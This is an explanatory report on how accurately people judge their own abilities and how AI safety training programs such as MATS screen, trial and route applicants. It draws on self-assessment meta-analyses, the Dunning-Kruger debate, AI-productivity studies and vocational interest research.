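# How well people judge their own aptitude, and how AI safety programs should screen, trial and place them

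## What a program has to decide, and how predictions of performance are measured

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, through research on AI systems and work on the rules that govern them. Field-building programs recruit people into the field, train them and pay them while they learn. Most applicants have done little of the work before, so a program has to estimate their aptitude, which is how well they would perform a kind of work after a reasonable period of learning it. Applicants make their own estimate first, when they decide whether to apply. A person's estimate of their own ability or performance is called a self-evaluation. Psychologists have studied both kinds of estimate for decades, mostly in schools and ordinary workplaces, and the AI safety field now has some selection records of its own.

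### One selection round

The fullest of these records comes from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship of roughly three months that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In the summer 2026 round, 2,203 people applied and MATS made offers to 126. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the stages in between.

| Point in the process | People | Share of all applicants | Share of the previous step |
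|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review (Stage 3) | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor group | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

In Stage 1, MATS applicants described their background and motivation and picked one or more research tracks. A large language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum bar. In Stage 2, a language model graded the application materials against written rubrics. For the empirical track, which was the largest, MATS combined these grades into a composite score (50% research skills, 35% technical execution, 15% soft skills) and sent roughly the top 600 people on. In Stage 3, applicants chose "streams", each a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda. Each stream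 reviewed its applicants and ranked the ones it wanted. Those near the top of the lists got offers, and the other 63 ranked applicants went on a waitlist.

Of the 2,077 people who got no offer, 1,399 (about two-thirds) left the process before mentor review, so their outcome depended on a form and the grades a language model gave it. This was the first MATS round with centralized review; in earlier rounds, each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS changed the process again for the winter 2027 round, when empirical applicants who passed Stage 1 took one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill before choosing streams.

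### What the jobs consist of

Technical research aims to make AI systems safe. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, places most of this work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on current models and spend much of their day programming. One might build an evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Another might work on interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms why a model behaves as it does. Theoretical researchers spend much of their time proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks for reasoning about future systems, and there are fewer jobs for them. A contributor to empirical research needs to be very good at programming, while a research lead, who proposes projects and sets direction, programs less and relies more on research taste, a sense of which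 experiments are worth running.

Policy work covers research, drafting, advice and government service on how AI should be governed. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, the research includes working out which policies would reduce the largest risks, which of them could pass, and how to enforce them. Policy fellows at MATS write memos, regulatory comments and comparative analyses for readers such as regulators, standards bodies and the governance teams of AI companies. A congressional staffer or agency official has to know which office does what and earn the trust of busy people, so someone who works alone and writes excellent memos may do badly in either job. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* rates political and relationship-building skills as highly as knowledge of the subject.

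Some work requires both technical and policy skills. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, the rule covered chips above a performance threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* recounts how, within months, the chipmaker Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed to put it just below the threshold. Writing a rule that prevents such workarounds takes someone who understands the hardware and can explain it to a legislator's staff.

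### What courses, fellowships and grants do

Programs help people into these jobs in several ways, some of which take far more resources than others. Courses and bootcamps teach the basics and take little time. ML4Good, an in-person bootcamp, lasts seven days. Fellowships put people to work on a research project under a senior mentor, usually for about three months. Some fellowships are a good deal harder to enter than others. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the chance of admission at about 5% for MATS and about 20% for SPAR, a part-time online fellowship, if a person applies to three to five SPAR projects.

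Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration through its *Career development and transition funding* program. One grant let a Microsoft software engineer leave her job for a master's degree in machine learning, and she now tests models at the UK AI Security Institute. Another helped a constitutional lawyer move into research on AI governance. The funder chose these examples for its own website, so they show what a grant can pay for but not how often grants work. MATS's report that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field also calls for caution, because many of them might have got there anyway.

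### Four decisions

Four separate decisions determine what becomes of any one person, and it is easy to run them together.

People decide whether to apply before the program knows they exist. The MATS record covers the 2,203 people who thought the application was worth an hour or two of their time. It contains nothing about those who read the page and decided they weren't good enough to apply. A program can still influence these people. When MATS (2026) announced its summer round, it urged readers to apply even if they did not meet every criterion.

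A program decides whom to admit, and when places are limited, it has to compare applicants with each other. The applicant who narrowly misses an offer may be capable of the work. Coefficient Giving's grants have no minimum or maximum number of awards, and the funder supports every application that clears its general bar. A rejection for these grants therefore means the funder judged the application to be below that bar, while a rejection from a program with a fixed number of places does not necessarily mean the applicant fell below a set standard.

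After a trial, which is a paid period of real work lasting weeks to months, the program and the participant each decide whether to continue. The twelve-week MATS summer program serves partly as a trial. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and the decision depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work they produced for the program's milestones. About 75% of fellows continue. By then the program has seen three months of each fellow's research, which is a much better basis for judgment than an application form.

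Routing means deciding which kind of role a person should pursue, which is separate from deciding whether to admit them. At MATS, applicants do much of this themselves when they choose tracks in Stage 1. A poor result on a coding test is a reason to doubt that someone should be a research engineer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could draft a good regulation. A program that measures only coding will therefore learn little about where else its rejected applicants might do well.

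### Predictors, criteria and correlation

All four decisions involve a prediction, which can be checked only against an outcome. Personnel psychologists call the information available beforehand the predictor and the outcome the criterion. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2003) gives ability tests and structured interviews as examples of predictors, and performance appraisals and peer reviews as examples of criteria. For a fellowship, the criterion might be the mentor's rating at the end of the program, or publications two years later. A fellow can do well on one and poorly on the other, so a program has to choose a criterion before it can check whether its test works. An offer of a place does not measure performance, because it reflects only what the selectors thought.

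Good criteria are harder to find in policy. 80,000 Hours warns that policy research takes a long time to show results, and that even after a government enacts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference. A program that trains both technical and policy people will therefore probably have better evidence about its technical screens than about its policy screens.

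A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measures move together. Suppose 100 fellows take a coding test and their mentors later rate them. The correlation is 1 if the points on a graph of ratings against scores fall on one rising straight line, and 0 if knowing a fellow's score doesn't help at all in guessing the rating. The usual symbol is r. This report uses ρ for a version computed from ranks alone, which is useful for lopsided outcomes such as citations. If the two most cited fellows have 2,000 and 60 citations, they count simply as first and second.

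Validity is the correlation between a predictor and later performance. If scores on a coding test correlate at 0.3 with mentor ratings, the test has a validity of 0.3 for mentor ratings. Its validity for publications could be higher, or zero.

### What a correlation of 0.3 amounts to

Few people have any feeling for what 0.3 means, and a conversion by Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, helps. Assume that predictor and outcome together follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Take everyone who is above the median on the predictor. The share of them who are also above the median on the outcome is

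1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At r = 0.3 this comes to about 60%, and at r = 0.5 to about 67%.

The formula has a short geometric proof. We can put both measures on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, call the predictor X, and write the outcome as Y = rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is the part of the outcome unrelated to the predictor. If we plot each person at the point (X, Z), the cloud of points is round because X and Z are independent and normal, so every direction from the center is equally likely. The people with X above 0 fill one half of the plane, and the people with Y above 0 fill another half, tilted from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The two halves overlap in a wedge of angle π − arccos(r). The half where X is above 0 spans an angle of π, so the share of its people who also have Y above 0 is 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals the expression above.

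Wuensch (2015), in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, uses old data on the heights of fathers and sons, which had a correlation of 0.40. If Joe is taller than average, there is a 63% chance that his son is too. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is also a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

If a program has 100 applicants for 50 places, choosing at random would on average admit 25 of the 50 people who would perform in the better half. Selecting on a test with a validity of 0.3 would admit 30. That is a real gain, but the program would still reject 20 of the better half and admit 20 of the worse half.

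### R², AUC, selection ratio and range restriction

R² is the share of variation in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so a validity of 0.3 gives an R² of 0.09, or 9%.

| Correlation (r) | R² with one predictor | Above the median on the outcome, among those above it on the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
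| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

Modest correlations look close to worthless in the R² column and more useful in the median column. Both columns are correct, but a program that has to choose between people anyway should give more weight to the median column, because it needs to know how often the better-scoring person turns out to be the better performer.

AUC ("area under the curve") applies when the outcome is a yes or a no. In selection records, it is the chance that a randomly chosen selected person scored above a randomly chosen unselected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, suppose three selected applicants scored 9, 7 and 4, and two unselected ones scored 6 and 3. The selected person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ruscio and Gera (2013) trace this kind of statistic to a 1992 proposal for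 an effect size that people without statistical training could understand. In its summer 2026 data, MATS (2026) found an AUC of 0.82 between the composite score and being ranked by a stream. That figure is partly built in, because the composite had helped decide which applicants reached the streams. It also measures only how well the score matched selection decisions, not how well the selected people went on to perform.

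The selection ratio is the share of applicants a program admits. In the MATS round it was 0.057 (126 of 2,203). The lower the ratio, the more the same test raises the average performance of those admitted. Suppose a program admits strictly from the top of one normally distributed score with a validity of 0.3. If it takes half of its applicants, those admitted will on average perform about a quarter of a standard deviation above the applicant mean. If it takes the top 5.7%, they will average about 0.6 of a standard deviation above it, and nearly three in four of them will be in the better-performing half of all applicants. These figures describe an ideal case, since no real program selects this mechanically.

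Scarce places also make the test harder to check afterwards because of range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when only people who scored high on the predictor are observed. Among professional basketball players, for example, height is a poor guide to who plays best because nearly all of them are tall. In the same ideal case, a test with a validity of 0.5 among all applicants would have a correlation of about 0.33 among the top half of scorers and about 0.21 among the top 5.7%. A program that looked only at its own fellows could therefore throw out a good test. The MATS composite's AUC was similarly lower among the people who reached Stage 3 (0.68) than across the whole pool (0.82), though part of the difference must come from the composite's own role in cutting the pool.

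Psychologists often report "operational validity", which is corrected for unreliable measurement of the criterion and, where appropriate, for range restriction. The correction for range restriction is easy to overdo. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, who revised the standard validity figures for hiring methods in 2022, found that earlier reviews had taken correction factors from studies that tested applicants and followed them up, and had applied them to studies of people already in the job. Restriction is usually small in studies of current employees, which made up about 80% of the total. According to Sackett and colleagues, it becomes serious in such studies when the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer and the score also correlates above 0.70 with whatever the employer hired on. MATS accepts 5.7% of applicants, so it meets the first condition. Whether a score meets the second depends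 on how heavily the selectors relied on it, so a program needs to keep every applicant's scores, including those of people it rejected.

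## How accurately people judge their own ability

In thousands of studies, psychologists have compared people's ratings of their own ability with their measured performance, and the correlation is usually near 0.3. At that correlation, about 60% of the people who rate themselves in the upper half of a group belong there, by Dunlap's conversion.

### What the meta-analyses found

The broadest estimate comes from *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014), which combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of the same question. Each meta-analysis compared people's ratings of their own ability, skill or knowledge with an outside measure such as a test score, a grade or a supervisor's rating. The average correlation between the two was 0.29, with every meta-analysis weighted equally, whether it covered 1,122 people or 125,308. The individual correlations ranged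 from 0.09 to 0.63, and 21 of the 22 were 0.39 or lower.

The correlation of 0.09 was for nonverbal skills, such as telling from a person's gaze whether he is lying. People make such judgments all the time but rarely find out whether they were right. The correlation of 0.63 was for language competence, where feedback is constant and there is usually a correct answer. That figure was probably too high. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers 67 studies and more than 68,500 people, reports a correlation of 0.47, which is still well above that for most other abilities.

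Some of the 22 meta-analyses reported separate results for different conditions, and Zell and Krizan averaged those too.

| Condition | Correlation with performance | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a specific skill, or of ability in general | 0.28, or 0.18 | 7 |
| Performance scored objectively, or by someone's judgment | 0.30, or 0.22 | 4 for each |
| Familiar task, or unfamiliar task | 0.32, or 0.26 | 2 |
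| Task of low, medium or high complexity | 0.32, 0.21 or 0.20 | 2 |
| Rating made after the task, or before it | 0.29, or 0.27 | 4 |

These comparisons are rough. Zell and Krizan did not test whether any of the differences was statistically significant, and some rest on little evidence. The 0.32 for simple tasks, for example, is the average of two meta-analyses, which found 0.10 and 0.53. The difference between objective and subjective scoring may also reflect the scoring more than self-knowledge, because supervisors' mistakes lower the correlation however well people know themselves. The effect of specificity has the best support, from seven meta-analyses, and it fits common sense, since someone estimating her free-throw shooting has less room for a flattering definition than someone estimating how athletic she is.

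People judge their intelligence no better. Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, pooled 154 correlations between self-estimated and tested cognitive ability and got 0.33. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024) extended their data to 115 samples and 36,833 people and got 0.30. In both studies, people judged their numerical ability best, perhaps because daily life involves many sums with a right answer. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis of people's estimates of how well they did on tasks, found a correlation of 0.32.

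The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so someone who guessed that everybody was average would have a typical error of 15 points. Using people's self-estimates, with a correlation of 0.33, would reduce the error to about 14. Freund and Kasten calculate that even a correlation of 0.80 would leave an error of 9.

Training courses often end with a survey asking participants how much they learned. Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of such ratings in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* and found that they correlated moderately with learning (Zell and Krizan list the correlation as 0.27) and more strongly with motivation and satisfaction. The ratings correlated more strongly with motivation than with learning even when people had practiced rating themselves and received feedback on their ratings. In nearly a third of the evaluation studies, researchers nevertheless treated the ratings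 as evidence of learning. Bootcamp graduates' reports that they learned a great deal are therefore better evidence that they enjoyed the course than that they learned from it.

### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

A correlation cannot show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. If every applicant added ten points to their self-rating, the correlation with performance would stay the same. The most famous claim about the direction of the error comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which argued that the least able people overrate themselves the most, because they would need the knowledge they lack to notice their mistakes.

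Kruger and Dunning ran four experiments on Cornell undergraduates. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The bottom quarter of students were at the 12th percentile on average and placed themselves at the 58th. The other three experiments used tests with right answers. Forty-five students took logic questions from a law school admissions guide, 84 took a grammar test, and 140 solved Wason selection problems, which involve working out which cards to turn over to check a rule about them. Afterward the students estimated how their scores ranked among their classmates'.

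| Test | Bottom quarter: true percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: true percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Wason problems | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

A few weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning looked for the missing knowledge more directly by asking students from the bottom and top quarters to grade five classmates' tests. The grades the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. After seeing how others did, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed that their classmates found the test as easy as they did. The bottom students did not lower their estimates, even though they had just seen work better than their own.

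In the Wason experiment, half the students got a short lesson in solving such problems, and then everyone went back over their own answers. The bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten. The 19 of them who got the lesson thought, on average, that they had solved 5.3 before it and 1.0 afterward. The 18 who got an unrelated task instead raised their average estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

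### How much of the effect is noise

The pattern in the table of percentiles could also be a statistical artifact. The critique *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* describes the effect as the gap between self-estimate and test score, shown for people grouped by test score. Because the test score is used both to group people and to calculate the gap, people with very low scores will tend to have a large positive gap even if everyone's self-estimate is a random number.

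A simple calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose self-estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with performance, nobody is biased, and both measures are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bottom quarter in performance averages −1.27, so its members' self-estimates average 0.3 × (−1.27) = −0.38, which is the 35th percentile. Their true average percentile is 12.5. Typical members therefore place themselves more than 20 points too high, although they are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. By the same calculation, the top quarter places itself near the 65th percentile, although its true average is 87.5. Averaging the members' percentiles, as Kruger and Dunning did, gives the 39th and 61st instead, because percentiles are limited to between 0 and 100 and extreme self-estimates therefore move the average less.

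A general upward bias accounts for the rest of the error. Kruger and Dunning's students put their ability at the 66th percentile on average, for both humor and logic, when the true average has to be 50. Such a bias enlarges the error at the bottom and shrinks it at the top. Kruger and Dunning rejected the noise explanation partly because noise alone should produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as their top quarter. That objection fails because noise and bias together produce this kind of imbalance.

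The pooled data closely fit a statistical explanation in which self-estimates are noisy and everyone overrates themselves by the same amount. In *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, the bottom quarter overestimated itself by 37 percentile points and the top quarter underestimated itself by 20. If self-estimates had a correlation of 0.25 with actual performance and no bias, the errors would be about 28 points in each direction. Adding nine points to everyone's self-placement changes the errors to 37 and 19. The paper favors a psychological explanation because the accuracy of self-estimates varied with the task and with when people made them, but task and timing could just as well change the amount of noise.

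Part of the apparent gap between people's ability and their estimates of it also comes from asking them about ranks. According to Scientific American, the bottom quarter on the logic test got about 10 of 20 questions right, the top quarter got about 17, and both guessed about 14. The class as a whole guessed 13.3 and got 12.9, so the average student knew his score quite well but was wrong about how it compared with other people's. This doesn't hold everywhere, since the weakest students on the grammar test thought they had 12.9 answers right and had 9.2.

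Noise cannot explain the training result, because the students' scores were already fixed when the lesson changed their estimates. The lesson let them see their errors, but the result comes from 37 people and an unusual task. The top quarter had perfect scores and the bottom quarter had almost nothing right, so one misunderstanding could make someone get nearly every question wrong. *The role of cognitive ability in self-efficacy and self-assessed test performance* offers some support from a different kind of task, a video-based test of customer-service judgment. People with high cognitive ability had a good idea of how they had done, while the perceived scores of people with low cognitive ability were unrelated to their actual scores.

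It seems likely that weak performers are somewhat worse at spotting their own mistakes, at least where knowing the rules and applying them are the same skill. But on all three tests in the table, the bottom quarter ranked itself below where the top quarter ranked itself, so the popular claim that the least skilled people are the most confident is wrong even about the original data. A confident applicant is still slightly more likely to be a good one. People also sometimes underrate themselves. Kruger and Dunning note that when people have no idea how to begin a task, such as rebuilding an engine, they tend to rate themselves as worse than their peers. Alignment research may well look like such a task to someone outside the field.

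### Why research aptitude is hard to judge from the inside

None of the 22 meta-analyses is specifically about research, so any figure for it has to be inferred. Most of the conditions associated with poor self-evaluation apply to AI safety research. "Would I be a good AI safety researcher?" is a very general question. The work combines programming, statistics, writing and research taste. Most applicants have done little of it, and it is usually judged by a mentor's opinion. Zell and Krizan's average correlations for general ratings, complex tasks and subjective scoring are all close to 0.2, which seems a reasonable guess for research too. At 0.2, about 56% of the people who rate themselves in the upper half would belong there.

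The nearest comparison is with the health professions, for which Ward et al. describe a 1991 review of 18 studies. When people assessed their factual knowledge, the correlations with outside measures ranged from 0.02 to 0.65. When they judged their work overall across an extended period, the highest correlation in six studies was 0.32. A fellow who assesses how their three months of research went is making the second kind of judgment.

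People judge their ability less accurately when feedback is slow and ambiguous. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs, but a researcher whose two-month experiment found nothing may never learn whether the idea was bad, the code had a bug or the effect was too small to see. Kruger and Dunning argue that success requires many things to go right, while one thing going wrong is enough for failure, so people can nearly always blame a failure on something other than their ability. Other people seldom correct them, since most of us avoid telling someone that their work is poor. Applicants therefore probably rate their own programming more accurately than their research taste.

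Policy applicants find it no easier to judge their own ability, because policy work is slow to show results. Part of the job is also reading people. If that resembles the nonverbal skills in Zell and Krizan's data, where self-ratings and performance had a correlation of 0.09, a program can learn almost nothing from an applicant's claim to be good with people.

### Self-evaluation with an AI assistant

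Applicants now do much of their work with AI tools, which makes it hard to tell how much of a good result is their own. The most striking evidence comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

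The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. They misjudged the direction of the effect even though they had long experience with the code and had recorded their own completion times. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a reduction, with economists estimating 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

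The slowdown finding is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had been in the original trial and 4% less for the new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect, but METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

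It is unclear whether people still misjudge their gain from AI as badly. METR (2026) knew of only one study that had compared the same people's estimated and measured gains, its own 2025 trial. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public output for only two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

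These studies are about speed. Results conflict on how well people judge the quality of what they produce with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 and 452 people solved law-school logic problems. In the first, people scored about 3 points higher with a language model than without one, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. With the model, the weakest performers no longer overestimated themselves more than the strongest. The paper also describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was gone.

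In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), by contrast, 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test, and on average they guessed too low. The average underestimate was 0.93 of a question in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with only an AI assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge themselves when they routinely hand work to AI. Because the review was designed to collect harms, it cannot show how often there are none.

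However this dispute turns out, work done with AI is weak evidence of what a person can do without it. Koch cites a field experiment with 994 students, in which those who practiced mathematics with a plain chatbot did 48% better during practice and then 17% worse than the control group on a test without it. A student who judged herself by the practice sessions would have overestimated how well she would do on the test. An applicant who rates his coding by last month's output may be making the same mistake, and the program cannot tell unless it asks how he produced it.

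### Which self-rating questions to ask

Freund and Kasten list the conditions under which a 1982 meta-analysis by Mabe and West found self-ratings to be most accurate. The question should match what the program will measure, concern past performance rather than future achievement, and name the group with which people are to compare themselves. Self-ratings were also more accurate when people had some practice in rating themselves, were sure of anonymity, and expected someone to check their answers against an objective measure.

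Later work supports asking specific questions more strongly than it supports giving people a comparison group. The evidence for specific questions includes Zell and Krizan's comparison and research on language learners, which found that the criteria people received, the number of questions and any training in self-assessment all affected accuracy. Improve with Metacognition's *Self-assessment and the Affective Quality of Metacognition* calls "I understand science" too broad to be useful and recommends tying each item to a particular challenge. Freund and Kasten found that a comparison group helped, but in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* the advantage disappeared after an adjustment for the ability in question and the kind of sample. Naming a group is still worthwhile, because "above average" means something different among undergraduates than among doctoral students, and the reader of the form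 has to know which group the applicant had in mind.

Here is how this might look on a fellowship application.

| Carries little information | Carries more |
|---|---|
| How good are you at machine learning research? | Which published results have you reproduced, and how close did you get to the original numbers? |
| Are you a strong programmer? | Describe the hardest bug you fixed in the past year. How long did it take, and what did an AI tool contribute? |
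| Do you write well? | In your last course with graded essays, roughly where did your grades fall among the students who took it? |
| Would you enjoy and succeed in policy work? | What have you written for a reader outside a university, and what did that reader do with it? |
| How much did you learn from our course? | How many of these ten problems do you expect to solve? (The problems follow.) |

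Applicants answer most of the better questions mainly with facts rather than self-ratings, so the program can draw its own conclusion. An applicant who knows that someone could check those facts has a reason to get them right.

Self-ratings that can't be checked become less informative when a place depends on them, because applications aren't anonymous and applicants have a motive to exaggerate. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the order of applicants would not change, but some people exaggerate a lot and others not at all. Suppose an honest self-rating has a correlation of 0.3 with performance, and each applicant adds an exaggeration that is unrelated to performance and varies as much between people as the honest ratings do. The correlation falls to 0.3/√2, or 0.21, and the applicants with the highest self-ratings will on average stand out as much for exaggeration as for honest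 confidence. It is hard to doubt that uneven exaggeration makes self-ratings less predictive, but the amount used here is an assumption, and Freund and Kasten could not find enough studies to test how anonymity affects self-ratings of cognitive ability.

A self-rating can be useful even if the program doesn't score it. Just before a work test, the program could ask applicants to predict how they will rank among those taking it, promise that the prediction won't affect the decision, and later send them both the prediction and the result. Freund and Kasten suggest that career counselors use the gap between the two in this way. Someone who predicted the 40th percentile and scored at the 80th would learn that she had underestimated how well she would do, which is useful even if the program doesn't accept her.

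## How interest relates to skill

Many people who wonder whether they would be good at research ask themselves instead whether they find it interesting. Interest could be informative if people are interested in what they are good at, perform better at work that interests them, or stay in it longer and are happier there. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Most of the research uses psychologist John Holland's scheme, which sorts interests into six types. Realistic interests are in tools and machines, Investigative interests in science and complex problems, and Artistic interests in creative expression. Social interests are in helping and teaching, Enterprising interests in leading and persuading, and Conventional interests in orderly work with records and data. People fill in a questionnaire, called an interest inventory, about which activities, school subjects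 and occupations they like, and get a score on each type. Technical AI safety research is clearly Investigative, but policy work is harder to place because it combines research with persuasion.

### Interest and measured ability

*Interests and intelligence* (Pässler, Beinicke and Hell, 2015) pooled 27 studies of 55,297 people who had taken both an interest inventory and an ability test.

| Type of interest | General intelligence | Verbal ability | Numerical ability | Spatial ability |
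|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Investigative | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Artistic | −0.03 | 0.22 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Social | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Enterprising | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Conventional | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Investigative interests and general intelligence have a correlation of 0.28. By Dunlap's conversion, this means that about 59% of people with above-median interest in science also have above-median intelligence. Pässler and colleagues corrected the correlation for measurement error, and it was 0.25 before correction.

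Interest and ability seem to be more closely related in adults. The correlation between Investigative interests and verbal ability was 0.16 in samples with an average age under 20 and 0.31 in older samples. For Realistic interests and numerical ability, the correlation was 0.22 in the younger samples and 0.47 in the older ones. Each of these figures comes from only two to four samples, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

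Pässler and colleagues expected people with Social and Enterprising interests to have better verbal ability, but found that they did not. None of the tests measured persuasion, so people who like persuading others may still be good at it. These studies provide no evidence either way on whether interest predicts skill in the part of policy work that involves dealing with people.

### Why interest is closer to confidence

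Self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do a particular kind of task, is much more closely related to interest than tested ability is. Rottinghaus, Larson and Borgen (2003) pooled 60 samples and found a relationship between self-efficacy and interest that QIC-WD's *Career Interests*, a research summary from a child welfare workforce center, describes as strong. Lubinski's *Neglected Aspects and Truncated Appraisals in Vocational Counseling* (2010) cites an overall correlation of 0.59 from the meta-analytic literature. At that correlation, 70% of people with above-median interest in a kind of work would also have above-median confidence in it.

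Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure confidence and ability. A confidence questionnaire can cover the same scientific activities as the interest inventory, whereas an intelligence test does not. Interest and confidence are also both self-reported, so people who tend to give enthusiastic answers will score high on both.

The weak correlation between interest and ability is what one would expect if people judge their own ability poorly. If interest were related to ability only through confidence, their correlation would be the product of each one's correlation with confidence, or about 0.59 × 0.3 = 0.18. The actual correlations between Investigative interests and the abilities in the table are somewhat higher, at 0.21 to 0.28. Some of the difference may come from the correction for measurement error, and some may arise because interested people practice more.

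An experiment shows that confidence can rise with interest while skill stays the same. Bonitz (2009), in *Experimental manipulation of vocational interests*, had 206 college students rate descriptions of jobs in information technology, sales and teaching. Some descriptions promised working conditions that people tend to value, and others promised less attractive ones. Bonitz, Larson and Armstrong (2010) report in *Interests, Self-Efficacy, and Choice Goals* that students were more interested in the attractive versions, and that this raised their confidence in their ability in those fields. Reading the descriptions could not have improved their skills. A program that advertises an exciting mission, good pay and famous mentors may likewise make readers more confident without making them more able.

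Lubinski argues that career counselors should measure ability directly. He gives the example of two students who have equally little confidence that they could succeed in a technical profession. One is in the top few percent at visualizing objects in three dimensions, and the other is in the bottom quarter. A counselor who had only their questionnaires would give both the same advice.

### Performance, persistence and satisfaction

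How well interest predicts performance depends on how interest is measured. The simplest measure is a person's score on a single scale, such as the one for Investigative, one of Holland's interest types. *Are you interested?* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2011) pooled 74 studies and found that single scales had an average validity of 0.14 for job performance and 0.26 for performance in training. For job performance, scales written for a particular job had a validity of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for scales measuring Holland's types.

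The alternative is to measure fit, or how closely a person's interests match the work. Someone who likes science, sales and sculpture equally may have a high Investigative score but still fit a research job less well than someone who likes science far more than anything else. Meta-analyses in 2011 and 2012 differed on how much fit adds. To try to resolve this, Nye, Su and colleagues (2017) combined 1,858 correlations from 92 studies. *Interest congruence and performance* reports an average correlation with performance of 0.32 for fit and 0.16 for interest scores alone, which Dunlap's conversion translates to 60% and 55%.

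A fellowship should probably expect a correlation below 0.32 among its own applicants. Nearly everyone who applies to do AI safety research is interested in it, and this narrow range of interest will shrink the correlation. *Impact of Interest Congruence on Study Outcomes* (Ertl, Hartmann and Wunderlich, 2022) describes one study of psychology students, all in the same field, that found no relation between interest fit and grades. The paper also warns that many of the older studies used crude measures of fit, which ignored half or more of Holland's six types. This could have made the published correlations too high or too low.

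Fit predicts persistence about as well as it predicts performance. *Vocational Interests and Performance* (Nye, Su and colleagues, 2012) pooled 60 studies and found that fit correlated 0.36 with persistence at work and 0.34 with persistence in education, according to Ertl and colleagues. Interest scores alone are also weaker predictors of persistence than fit is. In Van Iddekinge and colleagues' data, they correlated −0.15 with actually leaving a job.

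Ertl and colleagues also followed 10,226 German university students from their first year. Whether students finished their degree depended more on how similar their interests were to their fellow students' than on how well their interests matched the occupation they were aiming for. Grades depended more on the match with the occupation. If fellowships work the same way, someone who is fascinated by AI safety but shares few of the other fellows' interests may do good work and still leave.

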